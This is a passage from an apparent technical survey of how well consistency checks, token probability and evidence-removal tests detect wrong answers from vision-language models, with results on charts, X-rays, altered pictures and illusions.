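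These figures also give the error rates among answers accepted at the median thresholds. If a user accepted only answers with agreement above 0.75, about 13% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B would be wrong. With a threshold of 0.67, about 15% of the accepted answers from InternVL2-8B would be wrong.

On 41 charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same wrong answer for all eight drawings. These stable errors make up about 13% of the charts on which its most common answer was wrong. The share is about 13% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 6% for InternVL2-8B. On NaturalBench, 40% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors stayed the same when the image changed. Redrawing may expose more errors because it changes the picture more. But chart questions also tend to have more possible wrong answers than NaturalBench's mostly two-way choices, which gives replies more room to vary.

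Near-unanimous errors are more common. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97 of a related set of 900 chart items incorrectly despite agreement of at least 0.75. These errors led Khanbayov and Kurban to test edits that change the chart's data.

### Agreement compared with token probability and resampling

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
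|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of agreement over drawings | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.771 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Gain in AUROC over resampling | 0.093 | 0.061 | 0.157 |

Agreement across redrawings ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than token probability did for two of the three models. For the third, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the difference of 0.009 is too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement across resampled answers predicted correctness less well than agreement across redrawings for all three models, although both methods used the same number of calls. This fits Huy and colleagues' finding that image noise worked better than resampling, and extends it to redrawing, a perturbation that provably preserves the answer.

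The AUROC figures use the same marking rule as the accuracy table, which raises the AUROC for agreement. About half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors are items on which no more than half of the replies agreed, and the rule counts nearly all such items as wrong. Recalculating from the published counts with only the items above one-half agreement lowers the AUROC for agreement to 0.74 for both Qwen models and 0.77 for InternVL2-8B. The AUROC for token probability might also fall on these items, so the recalculation doesn't show which score is better there.

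Agreement adds information that token probability doesn't contain. Khanbayov and Kurban combined the two in a simple statistical model. Compared with token probability alone, the combination raised AUROC by 0.103 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.027 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.053 for InternVL2-8B.

Which score does better also depends on the type of chart. Agreement did much better on charts with a logarithmic axis (0.969 against 0.835), while token probability did better on scatter plots (0.903 against 0.804) and stacked bars (0.909 against 0.829). These last two chart types also account for most of the items on which the wrong replies concentrated on one answer, as one would expect if concentrated errors make agreement misleading. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 150 of the 215 items used to estimate $L$ came from scatter plots. The median for that model therefore mainly reflects its errors on scatter plots, and a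 different mix of charts could give a different threshold.

Taking the most common reply also improves the answers themselves:

| Share of answers correct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawing | 64.4% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Vote over eight samples, same drawing | 64.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Vote over eight drawings | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |

Voting over repeated samples barely helps. By contrast, a new drawing or added noise can make another answer more probable, so a misreading that occurs only in some drawing styles can be outvoted. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because resampling needs random decoding, which the runs over drawings didn't use.

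Agreement also predicts correctness better when there are more drawings. In a separate analysis, its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75 with two drawings, 0.78 to 0.85 with four and 0.82 to 0.91 with eight. Voting over two drawings was two to three percentage points less accurate than using one. One reason is that the vote on numerical questions takes the median, which for two numbers is their average, so one wrong reading can make the answer wrong even when the other is right.

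### The plotting library and a software fault

To find out which style changes alter the answer, Khanbayov and Kurban compared pairs of charts of the same data. Answers differed for 45.7% of pairs drawn with different plotting libraries and 35.5% of pairs drawn with the same library. This 10.2-point difference is more than twice the next largest effect, which was 4.3 points for bar labels. Bar direction had an effect of 1.9 points, and the effects of the other eleven factors were indistinguishable from zero.

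Anyone who can make only a few drawings should therefore change the library first. The library is the largest single cause of disagreement, but it doesn't account for most of it, since more than a third of same-library pairs still disagreed. Switching libraries is also a less cosmetic change than switching colours.

A software fault showed how much the plotting library matters. The program that exported Plotly charts failed whenever its folder's name contained a space, and the generator then used Matplotlib instead, so one round of the experiment contained no Plotly charts. In that round, token probability beat agreement for all three models, and agreement over drawings had an AUROC 0.054 lower than resampling. The researchers checked several other explanations before noticing that they couldn't calculate the library's effect, because no item had drawings from both libraries. After they repaired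 the fault and repeated the runs, agreement over drawings again had a higher AUROC than resampling, by 0.102 on average.

The faulty round accidentally tested what happens when the library is held fixed, which the researchers say they could not test on the corrected data. The result suggests that agreement over drawings can lose its advantage when the drawings don't differ in the feature that most affects the model, even if many other features vary. Voting over drawings still improved accuracy in that round, so the remaining style changes corrected some errors.

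### Does the threshold carry over to other models and tasks?

The charts are synthetic, with made-up labels, and Khanbayov and Kurban did not test redrawn versions of real ones. All three models are small and date from early 2025 or earlier, and two belong to the same family. The study also didn't compare its perturbations with ordinary image changes such as noise or small shifts, so it can't show that a perturbation proven to preserve the answer gives a better score than one that only probably preserves it.

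Results from text models suggest that no fixed level of agreement works for every model and task. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to four-option, graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the most common one was still wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, the figure was 28%. On the charts, about 13% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were wrong when it gave the same answer for at least seven of eight drawings.

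Reasoning may also raise the threshold. Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two text models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. This match rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on the same set of science questions, it rose from 65% to 77%. The leading wrong answer's share of the wrong probability, $1/L$, lies on average between the match rate and its square root. With reasoning on, that share therefore averaged roughly 0.77 to 0.88, so a typical threshold would be at least as high as for the chart models.

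Larger vision-language models also repeat their mistakes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to follow a spiral line and list its eight coloured dots in order. There are 40,320 possible orders, so two random mistakes would almost never match. Yet when a model failed twice on the same image, it gave the same wrong order between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Having many possible wrong answers therefore doesn't ensure that a model's errors will differ.

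In Shi, Gan and Jiang's *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to click on a named element in a screenshot. Disagreement with a second call to the same model exposed only 17% of GPT-6.1's mistakes, while disagreement with a cheaper model exposed 61%, though it also flagged more clicks overall. Both experiments repeated the query instead of perturbing it, so they don't give a value of $L$ for perturbed images. They do suggest that models much stronger than the three tested on charts can make highly concentrated errors, in which case a threshold measured on those three could be too low.

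## Why does a confidently wrong model keep giving the same answer?

A confidently wrong model scores its wrong answer far above the right one. Yang and colleagues' formula implies that mild perturbations rarely reverse such a large gap. Experiments point to three sources of that gap. The model may answer from its language prior and barely use the image, recall a familiar picture instead of the altered one it is shown, or misread the image in the same way each time.

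### Answering from the question

A language prior is a model's tendency to favor an answer based on the question and its training, before it uses the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question "Is there cardiomegaly?" (an enlarged heart) puts the model's internal score for "yes" 3 points above "no", and an X-ray of a normal heart cuts that lead to 2. The model still answers "yes", with a probability of 0.88. A paraphrase is about the same finding, so it usually triggers the same prior.

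Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, looked for such answers to yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They put each question to a model in its original wording and in several paraphrases, then asked the original again without the X-ray. An item is consistent if every wording gets the same answer, and image-reliant if removing the X-ray changes the answer. This gives four groups:

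| | Answer changes without the X-ray | Answer stays the same without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Not consistent** | Fragile | Worst |

They tested two models as released and three fine-tuned versions. PadChest is the Spanish dataset from their entropy study, and 81% of its questions have the answer "yes". They also used a small sample of MIMIC-CXR, a large American dataset, with about as many "yes" as "no" answers in the sample.

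| Model and dataset | Items | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, PadChest | 732 | 0 | 5 | 721 | 6 |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 78 | 3 | 13 | 51 | 11 |
| MedGemma-4B, PadChest | 861 | 80 | 412 | 78 | 291 |
| MedGemma-4B, MIMIC-CXR | 98 | 31 | 13 | 25 | 29 |

LLaVA-Rad's flip rate on PadChest was only 1.5%, but on 98.5% of the items its answer was consistent and stayed the same without the X-ray. The published accuracies imply that it got 127 items wrong and that 126 of these errors were stable, so rewording the questions exposed almost none of its mistakes.

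"Dangerous" answers also had lower entropy on average than "Fragile" ones, so a confidence threshold would tend to accept them. This comparison pools all five models on PadChest. LLaVA-Rad supplies about a third of the "Dangerous" answers and the unmodified MedGemma more than half of the "Fragile" ones, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is consistent with the researchers' earlier finding that low-entropy answers are more likely to stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

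### Does an unchanged answer mean that the model ignored the X-ray?

A model can use an X-ray and still give the answer it would have guessed without one. For example, a perfect model that is always right and always consistent, but guesses "yes" when it has no image, would give the same answer with and without the X-ray on 81% of PadChest questions. Those answers would all count as "Dangerous". Sadanandan and Behzadan propose flagging any model with more than 50% "Dangerous" answers, so their rule would flag this perfect model.

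LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is well above what the perfect model would score. Seeing the X-ray changed its answer on only five items. It was right on all five, but without any X-rays its accuracy would have fallen only from 82.6% to 82.0%. Always answering "yes" would have done about as well, because most of the correct answers were "yes". In a clinic where one patient in ten has the finding, that strategy would be right 10% of the time.

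The results on MIMIC-CXR are less extreme. A model that read every X-ray correctly, and guessed "yes" when the X-ray was removed, would keep the same answer about half the time. LLaVA-Rad kept the same answer on 79% of items, and MedGemma on 55%. This is good evidence that LLaVA-Rad relies heavily on its prior, but little evidence that MedGemma does.

LLaVA-Rad doesn't ignore the image completely, since removing the X-ray measurably shifted its probabilities on nearly every PadChest item, but the shift was seldom large enough to change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested all five models by replacing each X-ray with five others chosen at random. Between 78% and 97% of the "Dangerous" answers stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset. This is stronger evidence than removal, because the model still receives an X-ray and only its content differs. But 26% to 77% of the "Ideal"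 answers also survived the swap, so some of them may depend on the presence of an image rather than on what it shows.

An answer that relies on the image can also be wrong. Removing the X-ray changed MedGemma's answer on 492 PadChest items, and the published accuracies imply that the answer with the X-ray was wrong on 486 of them. Since the questions allow only "yes" or "no", MedGemma must have been right on those 486 without the X-ray. Its overall accuracy would then be 98% without images and 42% with them. Always answering "yes" would give only 81%, so the wording of the questions probably reveals many of the answers. These figures need some caution, because the same researchers' entropy study reported 79% accuracy for the unmodified MedGemma on PadChest.

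Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared flip rates with the share of "Dangerous" answers across ten combinations of model and dataset, six of which involve fine-tuned versions. The correlation was −0.89, which they interpret as a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. Part of it is built in, because an item that flips can't be "Dangerous". If $F$ is the flip rate and $u$ is the share of consistent items whose answer stays the same without the X-ray, then

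$$\text{Dangerous share} = (1-F)\,u$$

Even if $u$ were the same for every model, the "Dangerous" share would fall as the flip rate rose. Correlating the flip rate with $u$ itself removes this effect and gives a correlation of −0.57. Leaving out MedGemma on PadChest, which has by far the highest flip rate, weakens it further, to −0.36. These ten points from two model families are weak evidence that more consistent models use images less. The LLaVA-Rad result doesn't depend on the correlation.

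### Questions about tissue slides

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* uses pathology slides to test both rewording and image removal, but SlideChat is the only vision-language model that went through both. SlideChat answered 74.8% of 1,227 multiple-choice questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it, a difference of five questions. Giving it the wrong slide made no detectable difference either. Another system, WSI-LLaVA, scored a few percentage points lower without the slide.

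Most of SlideChat's prior seems to come from its training on slide questions. The text model inside it, Qwen2.5-7B, got only 43.5% right without slides, close to the 40.7% from always choosing the most common option letter. SlideChat scored about 31 points higher without seeing any tissue. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat's accuracy dropped below 40.7%, so it usually chose one of the wrong options.

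SlideChat was also the most stable of the four systems in the rewording test, as expected if its answers came mainly from the question. But it changed about a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question varied. So a model that barely uses the image can be inconsistent too, since its prior may depend on wording. The study compares accuracy with and without the slide, not individual answers, so we can't use it to sort SlideChat's items into the four groups.

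### Recalling the familiar picture

A model may also use the image just enough to recognise the subject, then answer from memory. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a three-legged bird, a five-legged puma and an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly.

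Average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17%, and 76% of the answers would have been correct for the familiar version. The 17% figure includes some unaltered optical illusions. Without them, accuracy would be 13%.

The results for animals with an extra leg show how stable these errors are. Vo and colleagues used two wordings of the question and three sizes of each picture. The models gave the right count 2% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs, so about 92% of all answers were the usual number. Even if each of the other 8% fell in a different pair of wordings, they would affect at most 16% of the pairs. The models must therefore have given the same wrong answer to both wordings at least 84% of the time. Running each experiment five times changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, and asking the models to check their answers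 helped only slightly.

The question doesn't name the animal, so these models had to see that the picture shows a bird before they could answer "two". Removing the picture might well change their answer, in which case the four-group framework would class this consistent, wrong answer as "Ideal".

The correct count may even be available inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95% of the time when it used the output of the part that processes images. The full model almost always answered four and was right 50% of the time, which is chance. The language part of the model apparently fails to use information it receives.

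This evidence calls for caution because the classifier learned from thousands of generated pictures and may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs. The full model also told four plain rectangles from five with only 66% accuracy, so it has some difficulty counting even when there is no familiar answer to recall.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) reports a larger test of 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered pictures, 77% were the usual count. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched the usual count about a third of the time. When the models wrote their own number instead of choosing an option, the share was 74%.

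Their experiments also help explain why ordinary perturbations don't expose these errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question had almost no effect, because the model recognises the parrot from the picture. A small shift or a paraphrase leaves the subject just as recognisable. Accuracy improved more when changes to the picture made the subject harder to recognise but left the relevant parts visible. When Alzahrani and colleagues heavily blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 percentage points. In Vo and colleagues' experiments, removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38%.

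### Do newer models make the same mistake?

The answer depends on the model and the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compared original and edited pictures in five areas and counted how often answers about the edited pictures matched the usual expectation.

| Models and task | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on altered pictures | Familiar answer on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
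| Five models, seven tasks (Vo and colleagues) | 100% | 17% | 76% |
| GPT-5, counting (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | 93% | 15% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, counting (*Seeing What Is Actually There*) | 84% | 20% | 74% |
| 16 models, counting (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 92% | 50% | 39% |

GPT-5 did much better on edited pictures from industry, where it was right 85% of the time. A strong prior for one subject is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do on another.

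In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures. Most of these runs had reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their average accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points, so a lack of reasoning explains only a small part of the gap.

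The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), which covers a family of ByteDance models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.4 on Vo and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 28.0, Gemini 3 Pro 50.6 and Seed2.0 Pro 77.4. These errors are therefore not inevitable in vision-language models. But a higher score could come from using the picture more or from training on similar pictures, and gains from such training might not carry over to other subjects.

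### Logically consistent and wrong

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. A model that knows the illusion can answer "the same" without comparing the circles. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed 27 classic illusions so that the textbook answer became wrong, for instance by making the two circles differ in size. It then asked 15 models opposite questions about each picture, such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and "Are they different in size?"

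This is a harder consistency check than paraphrasing, since a model that answers "yes" to everything fails it. GPT-5 gave logically matching answers to 92.3% of the pairs, with both answers right for 61.2% and both wrong for 31.1%. In the remaining 7.7%, the answers contradicted each other, so exactly one was right.

Matching pairs accounted for 94% of GPT-5's right answers and 89% of its wrong ones. Logical consistency therefore predicts correctness barely better than chance here, with an AUROC of 0.53. The researchers designed many of the pictures to mislead, so the AUROC would probably be higher on ordinary photographs.

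Sun and colleagues also made versions of each picture without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. The table gives the share of pictures on which a model answered both opposite questions correctly.

| Model | Classic illusion | Changed illusion | Same picture without the illusion | Changed picture without the illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
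| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% |

GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 87 points when the researchers changed the illusion, but by only 44 when they made the same change to images without the illusion. The extra loss suggests that recognising the illusion made GPT-5 fall back on the textbook answer. Its accuracy on changed illusions stayed between 0% and 5% however large the change, even when people could easily see it. Memory doesn't fully explain the errors, though, because GPT-5 also missed many differences when there was no illusion to recognise.

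When GPT-5 was told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy rose by 64 points on changed size illusions but fell by 84 points on unchanged ones. Sun and colleagues take the rise as evidence that GPT-5 could see the difference all along. But it may have switched from nearly always answering "the same" to nearly always answering "different", which would produce similar figures without any better perception.

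### Misreading the image in the same way

Suppose a model matches every bar in a chart to the label one place to the right, so it gives South the value of Site D. Changing the colours or rewording the question won't correct the answer unless it also changes how the model matches bars to labels.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested descriptions of scientific figures and found that the most common accuracy error was attaching the wrong label. Image noise had a negligible effect on the quality of the descriptions, while rotating the figures lowered it by 19.4 points on average. Noise is therefore unlikely to change many of these wrong labels. However, the study compares average quality, so it can't show how often a model repeated the same wrong label.

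Hong and colleagues' spiral-tracing test provides better evidence of repetition, because models often gave the same wrong order of coloured dots. Neither the question nor common knowledge suggests an order for the dots, so a prior is an unlikely cause. More plausibly, the model loses track of the line at the same crossing or gap each time.

Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen models also point to poor perception. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered both questions correctly for only 23.8% of the changed pictures that contained no illusion, compared with 17.8% of the changed illusions. It was bad at seeing the difference with or without a textbook answer to recall. To separate memory from perception, Sun and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy on illusions by the loss on the matching pictures without them:

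$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy lost when the illusion changes}}{\text{accuracy lost when the matching picture changes}}$$

$R$ is 1.97 for GPT-5, 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The paper interprets values above 1 as a sign of memory and values below 1 as a sign of weak perception. The ratio is less reliable for models that do badly on the classic illusions, because they have little accuracy to lose. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered only 22% of those correctly, so it could lose at most 22 points there, compared with the 64 points it lost on the matching pictures. Its $R$ of 0.13 is partly a result of that limit.

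Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. Models counted that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that fit the pattern. Since the researchers invented the grids, the models can't have learned them in training. They seem to have inferred the odd cell's count from its neighbours, so an altered copy of the image that keeps the pattern would tend to produce the same mistake.

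Perturbations work better when a misreading depends on a detail they change. For example, some errors on Khanbayov and Kurban's charts occurred only when the charts were drawn in certain styles.

### Do stable errors become rarer as models grow?

The best measurements come from text-only models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if all 15 resampled answers have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

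A growing share of the remaining errors is therefore self-consistent, although this doesn't make a consistent answer less trustworthy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model and a larger one each answer 1,000 questions. The small model gives 500 consistent answers and makes 400 errors, 100 of them consistent. The larger model gives 850 consistent answers and makes 200 errors, also with 100 of them consistent. The error rate among consistent answers falls from 20% to about 12%, but the share of errors that consistency can't expose rises from a quarter to a half.

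Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate self-consistent errors from correct answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. Most of this failure follows from the definition of a self-consistent error, since answers that all mean the same have almost no semantic entropy. The results for token probability are more informative because that score doesn't depend on comparing samples. Its AUROC was 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors and 0.65 to 0.86 on the others. The models were often about as confident in their self-consistent errors as in their correct answers.

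A classifier trained on the models' internal activations was better at detecting self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The model can contain information about the error that doesn't affect its answer, as with the legs in Vo and colleagues' pictures.

These results may not carry over fully to questions about images. Resampling leaves the input unchanged, so some self-consistent errors might change when the input is perturbed, as the "pouch" answer did when Huy and colleagues added noise. Studies of altered pictures also disagree about the effect of model size. Vo and colleagues found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite within most of the open model families they tested, with Gemma-3 as the exception.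 Seed2.0 Pro also outscored the smaller Seed2.0 Mini on Vo and colleagues' benchmark, 77.4 to 58.4.

Models also seem more likely to share errors that are based on common knowledge. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a text question, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. On Vo and colleagues' animal pictures, 92% of all answers wrongly gave the usual number of legs, so an average pair of the five models must have given the same wrong answer at least 84% of the time. Agreement between those models would have been no better a sign of correctness than agreement between two wordings of the question.

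## Which tests can expose an error that consistency misses?

A paraphrase or a small shift can't expose a wrong answer if it leaves the cause of the error in place. Some tests instead make a change that should affect the answer, such as hiding the evidence or editing the picture so that the correct answer changes by a known amount.

### Removing the evidence

The test that takes the least compute is to ask the question again without the image, which needs only one extra call. If the answer stays the same, the model may have taken it from its language prior, as LLaVA-Rad apparently did for most X-ray questions. But this test also flags correct answers that the model would have guessed without the image. Comparing the answer's probability with and without the image is more sensitive, because hiding the image can lower that probability without changing the answer.

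In *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty*, Avestimehr, Aye and colleagues (2025) remove only the part of the image relevant to the question and compare the model's output probabilities with and without it. They hypothesize that the probabilities stay similar when an answer is unreliable. In tests of four models on A-OKVQA, the method did about as well overall as existing probability-based methods, even when it compared only the first token of the answer. That makes it a reasonable alternative, but doesn't show that it catches the errors other methods miss.

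The researcher also has to find the relevant part of the image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a language model identifies the object the question is about, a detector locates it, and a third program traces its outline so its pixels can be blacked out. The procedure keeps only images with a single, clearly identifiable target. It would not suit questions about how two objects relate, or about whether an object is present when the image doesn't contain it.

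Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, avoid this step by using the model's own attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the image contributes as the model writes its answer. They hide the parts with the highest weights and measure how much the model's uncertainty rises. If $H_{\text{full}}$ is the average entropy of the token probabilities with the whole image and $H_{\text{masked}}$ is the same average with those parts hidden, the score is

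$$u = H_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{full}})$$

A high score suggests a wrong answer. Suppose a model is equally sure of two answers, with an entropy of 0.3 for each. Hiding the evidence raises the entropy to 1.0 for one answer and leaves it at 0.3 for the other. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are −0.4 and 0.3, so the answer that didn't depend on the evidence counts as riskier.

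Park and colleagues tested the two parts of the score separately on VILP, the dataset in which some pictures contradict the answer the question suggests. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary pictures | LLaVA-1.5-7B, misleading pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy with the full image | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
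| Rise in entropy when evidence is hidden | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| Both combined | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

On misleading pictures, entropy alone did slightly worse than chance, while the rise in entropy was informative. This makes sense because the prior favors a wrong answer on these pictures, so a correct answer must come from the picture itself. On ordinary pictures the prior is often right, so dependence on the image is a weaker sign of correctness. A user who doesn't know which kind of picture to expect needs the combined score.

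Across all VILP pictures, the combined score was 0.770 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.637 for semantic entropy. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the combined score was 0.641, close to the 0.650 that Huy and colleagues obtained by adding noise, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

Hiding only the relevant part of an image works slightly better than using a blank image. On a dataset that marks the relevant region of each image, hiding that region gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.778 for hiding the parts chosen by attention and 0.752 for a blank image. For two other models, hiding the marked region beat the blank image by only about 0.02. A blank image gives most of the benefit and needs only output probabilities, whereas choosing regions by attention needs weights that aren't available for closed models. Park and colleagues also found the method faster than two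 alternatives, at 0.7 seconds per question for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 7 seconds for semantic entropy and 14 for VL-Uncertainty.

None of these tests can expose a model that uses the picture but misreads it. If a model reads every bar in a chart 10 units too high, hiding the chart will probably change its answer or lower its confidence. The wrong answer then counts as well grounded in the chart.

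### Answering by way of smaller questions

A model may give a wrong answer directly but answer simpler questions about the same picture correctly. Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, use this to check an answer:

1. The vision-language model answers the original question.
2. Another vision-language model breaks the question into about four smaller ones.
3. The model under test answers these.
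4. That model and a separate text-only model each work out an answer to the original question from the smaller answers.
5. If the new answer differs from the direct one, the method marks the direct answer as unreliable.

If the two models in step 4 lead to different verdicts, a second round of smaller questions follows. In one published example, the model under test correctly identified some birds as geese but still repeated its wrong direct answer. The text-only model reached a different answer from the same information, which exposed the error.

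The researchers tested three older models on six sets of questions. They report the Brier score, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the share of verdicts that are wrong. A verdict is wrong if the method trusted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The table gives averages over the six sets, and its first row is 100% minus each model's accuracy.

| Wrong verdicts | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Idefics2-8B | InternVL1.5 |
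|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting every answer | 50.1% | 40.2% | 32.1% |
| Token probability above a threshold | 37.4% | 35.6% | 27.6% |
| Agreement over four paraphrases | 34.3% | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| Smaller questions, both reasoning models | 31.4% | 30.5% | 29.1% |
| Smaller questions, best setting for each model | 31.3% | 30.5% | 26.8% |

Smaller questions gave fewer wrong verdicts than paraphrases for all three models. For InternVL1.5, agreement over paraphrases was barely better than trusting every answer. But the last row uses a different setting for each model, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. With the same setting for every model, the method did worse than token probability for InternVL1.5. The researchers also tuned the rival methods' thresholds on these results, so the comparison isn't entirely one-sided.

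The published figures can't show how many stable errors the method catches, because a fall in wrong verdicts could come from catching more errors or from rejecting fewer correct answers. The researchers also report effective reliability, which is the share of all answers that are correct and trusted minus the share that are wrong and trusted. This figure plus the share of wrong verdicts always equals the model's accuracy, so it adds no new information about the method.

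In principle, smaller questions help when the model can read the relevant facts but combines them incorrectly. They help less when the smaller answers contain the same misreading. A model that repeatedly answers that a three-legged bird has two legs would probably give the same count in response to a smaller question.

The method took about 5.2 seconds per question on A-OKVQA, compared with 3.9 for paraphrases and 0.16 for a direct answer. Writing the smaller questions took most of that time, but several models can share one set.

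### Changes that should alter the answer

An equivariance test changes the input so that the correct answer should change in a known way. *The Art of Interrogation* (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Is the boy to the left of the cat?" Mirroring the photograph or swapping the boy and the cat in the question reverses the correct answer, and doing both restores it. An evaluator can check whether a model's answers follow this pattern without knowing where the boy is.

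A model that says "yes" regardless of the picture fails the mirror test, but a model that always confuses left with right can pass with two wrong answers. If the boy is on the left, it says "no" to the original and "yes" to the mirrored copy, so its answer reverses as the test requires.

In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban work out exactly which errors escape in this way. Let $a^*$ be the correct answer, $e$ the model's misreading and $\varphi$ the effect that an edit should have on the answer. The model answers $e(a^*)$ to the original chart and $e(\varphi(a^*))$ to the edited one. A user who doesn't know $a^*$ can only apply the expected change to the model's original answer, which gives $\varphi(e(a^*))$. The error escapes when the two agree:

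$$e(\varphi(a^*)) = \varphi(e(a^*))$$

An edit fails to expose an error exactly when misreading and editing give the same result in either order. Suppose the true value is 40 and the model reads 50 because it always adds 10.

| Edit | New true value | Model's reading | Expected from its first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the style | 40 | 50 | 50 | Escapes |
| Double the data | 80 | 90 | 100 | Exposed |
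| Add 5 to the data | 45 | 55 | 55 | Escapes |

Changing the style doesn't change the correct answer, so an invariance test can't detect a misreading that doesn't depend on style, however many times one repeats it.

The results differ if the true value is 40 and the model reads 50 because it always reads 25% too high. Doubling the data then gives a reading of 100, exactly as expected, so the test misses the error. Adding 40 exposes it, because the true value becomes 80 and the model reads 100 instead of the expected 90. The added amount has to be large enough, since adding 5 would give a reading of 56.25 instead of the expected 55, and a 5% tolerance would hide the difference.

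Both examples are cases of a straight-line error, $e(a) = \alpha a + \beta$. The mismatches produced by multiplying the data by $c$ and by adding $\delta$ are

$$e(ca) - c\,e(a) = \beta(1-c) \qquad\qquad e(a+\delta) - \bigl(e(a)+\delta\bigr) = \delta(\alpha-1)$$

Multiplying exposes every straight-line error with a constant part ($\beta \neq 0$), and adding exposes every one with the wrong slope ($\alpha \neq 1$), so no straight-line error passes both tests. This includes an answer taken entirely from a prior, which is a line with $\alpha = 0$. For example, a model that always says a bird has two legs will still say two after an edit adds another leg.

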